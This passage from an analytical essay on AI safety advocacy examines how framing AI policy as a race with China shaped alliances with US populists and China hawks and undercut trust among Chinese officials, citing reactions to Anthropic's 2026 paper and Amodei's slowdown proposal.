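The populist right had Republican voters, which the advocates most lacked. National conservatives dislike technology companies for many reasons, including job losses, addictive products and threats to religion. They also complain that racing China would mean giving up a better future for Americans' children. The China argument was a poor way to reach people who held that view.

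Advocates disagree about whether they want these allies. Some are happy to work with anyone who would stop the development of AGI, whatever the reason. Others reply that people who want the United States to leave the United Nations won't support a treaty with China, and that the movement follows its leader too closely to be reliable. Leicht was also wary in 2025, because he thought that populists understood the technology poorly and that members of Congress proposing bills with little chance of passing might act differently once they had to govern. But Bannon's letter the following year asked for compulsory testing, so at least some populists took up a central demand of the advocates. Funding from effective altruists and the cultural distance between San Francisco and the religious right kept the two sides apart more than disagreement over China did.

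The argument was supposed to win over China hawks. They gave advocates hearings, including one where Mark Beall warned the House committee about superintelligence, and votes on chips, including the 42 to 2 vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act. A few, such as Josh Hawley, also supported rules for American developers.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, is probably more typical. He backed the chip limits, but in September he said Congress wouldn't lead on regulating AI safety and called losing America's edge over China a "national security threat" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, citing Axios). He accepted that AI needed some guardrails. On the whole, the hawks gave advocates the policy they themselves already wanted.

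### Whether the American groups would have stayed away anyway

Defenders can reasonably say that the advocates lost few allies they would otherwise have had. The ethics researchers objected to the advocates' priorities in 2023, open-source developers objected to licensing and liability, and the populist right distrusted Silicon Valley and its donors. None of these objections depended on a view about China. Several of the groups also cooperated to support or defeat specific bills, most clearly in the 99 to 1 vote on state laws, without requiring one another to agree about China first.

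This is persuasive about the quarrels on record, but groups that the advocates never approached would not appear in that record. The advocates came to know security officials better than union leaders partly because their main funder had spent so much on CSET. Similar spending on other groups might have won allies earlier, though a foundation linked to technology billionaires would have had trouble gaining a union's trust.

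### Chinese researchers and officials

The damage is easiest to trace in China, the one country that competes closely with the United States. Chinese researchers and officials could help bring about restraint there, which no American ally could do.

In the summer of 2025 Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when Trump's officials published their AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan's first line, on a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Brakel had hoped that Washington would strengthen those people. The complaint comes secondhand from one unnamed person, and Trump's officials would probably have written the line without help from AI safety advocates.

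Anthropic's paper of May 2026 is harder to disown, because a company founded out of fear of AI wrote it. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and sets the rules for everyone else. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that the company was protecting its profits. Three weeks later the same newspaper published Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which complains that Anthropic recommended tougher measures when it could have recommended dialogue.

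So when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Chinese commentators already had an explanation for his motives. China Daily, another state newspaper, called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast. Chen reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper efforts at global governance. Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan, said containing China was diverting attention from safety. Amodei's plan depended on America keeping its lead, so Chinese officials could easily conclude that he wanted China to accept second place.

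Some of the distrust came from Americans who know China well. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares the company's policy papers to religious doctrine and says they show unfounded confidence in beliefs that nobody questions. This is better evidence that Anthropic lost credibility than criticism in Chinese state newspapers, because the newsletter has no obvious motive to attack an American company that lobbies against China.

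Beijing might well have rejected the proposal anyway. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. That suggests China would have received a proposal without that premise more favorably. But China also rejected the idea of a coordinated slowdown, and so did the Trump administration, so in September there was no American offer that the China argument could have undermined.

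Cooperation continued despite the argument. In the same weeks, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that discussed some of the existential risks and suggested that American companies were hypocrites. The Chinese technology company ByteDance has formed a team to work on alignment, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. The two governments also began their talks.

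Americans who cooperate with Chinese scientists have also drawn criticism for it. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" when he held his panel with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, although he later led the talks with Beijing. Steven Kelly and Mark Beall also went to China that spring, and their security careers probably protected them from the same accusation. They needed that protection partly because the China argument had helped to make such work suspect.
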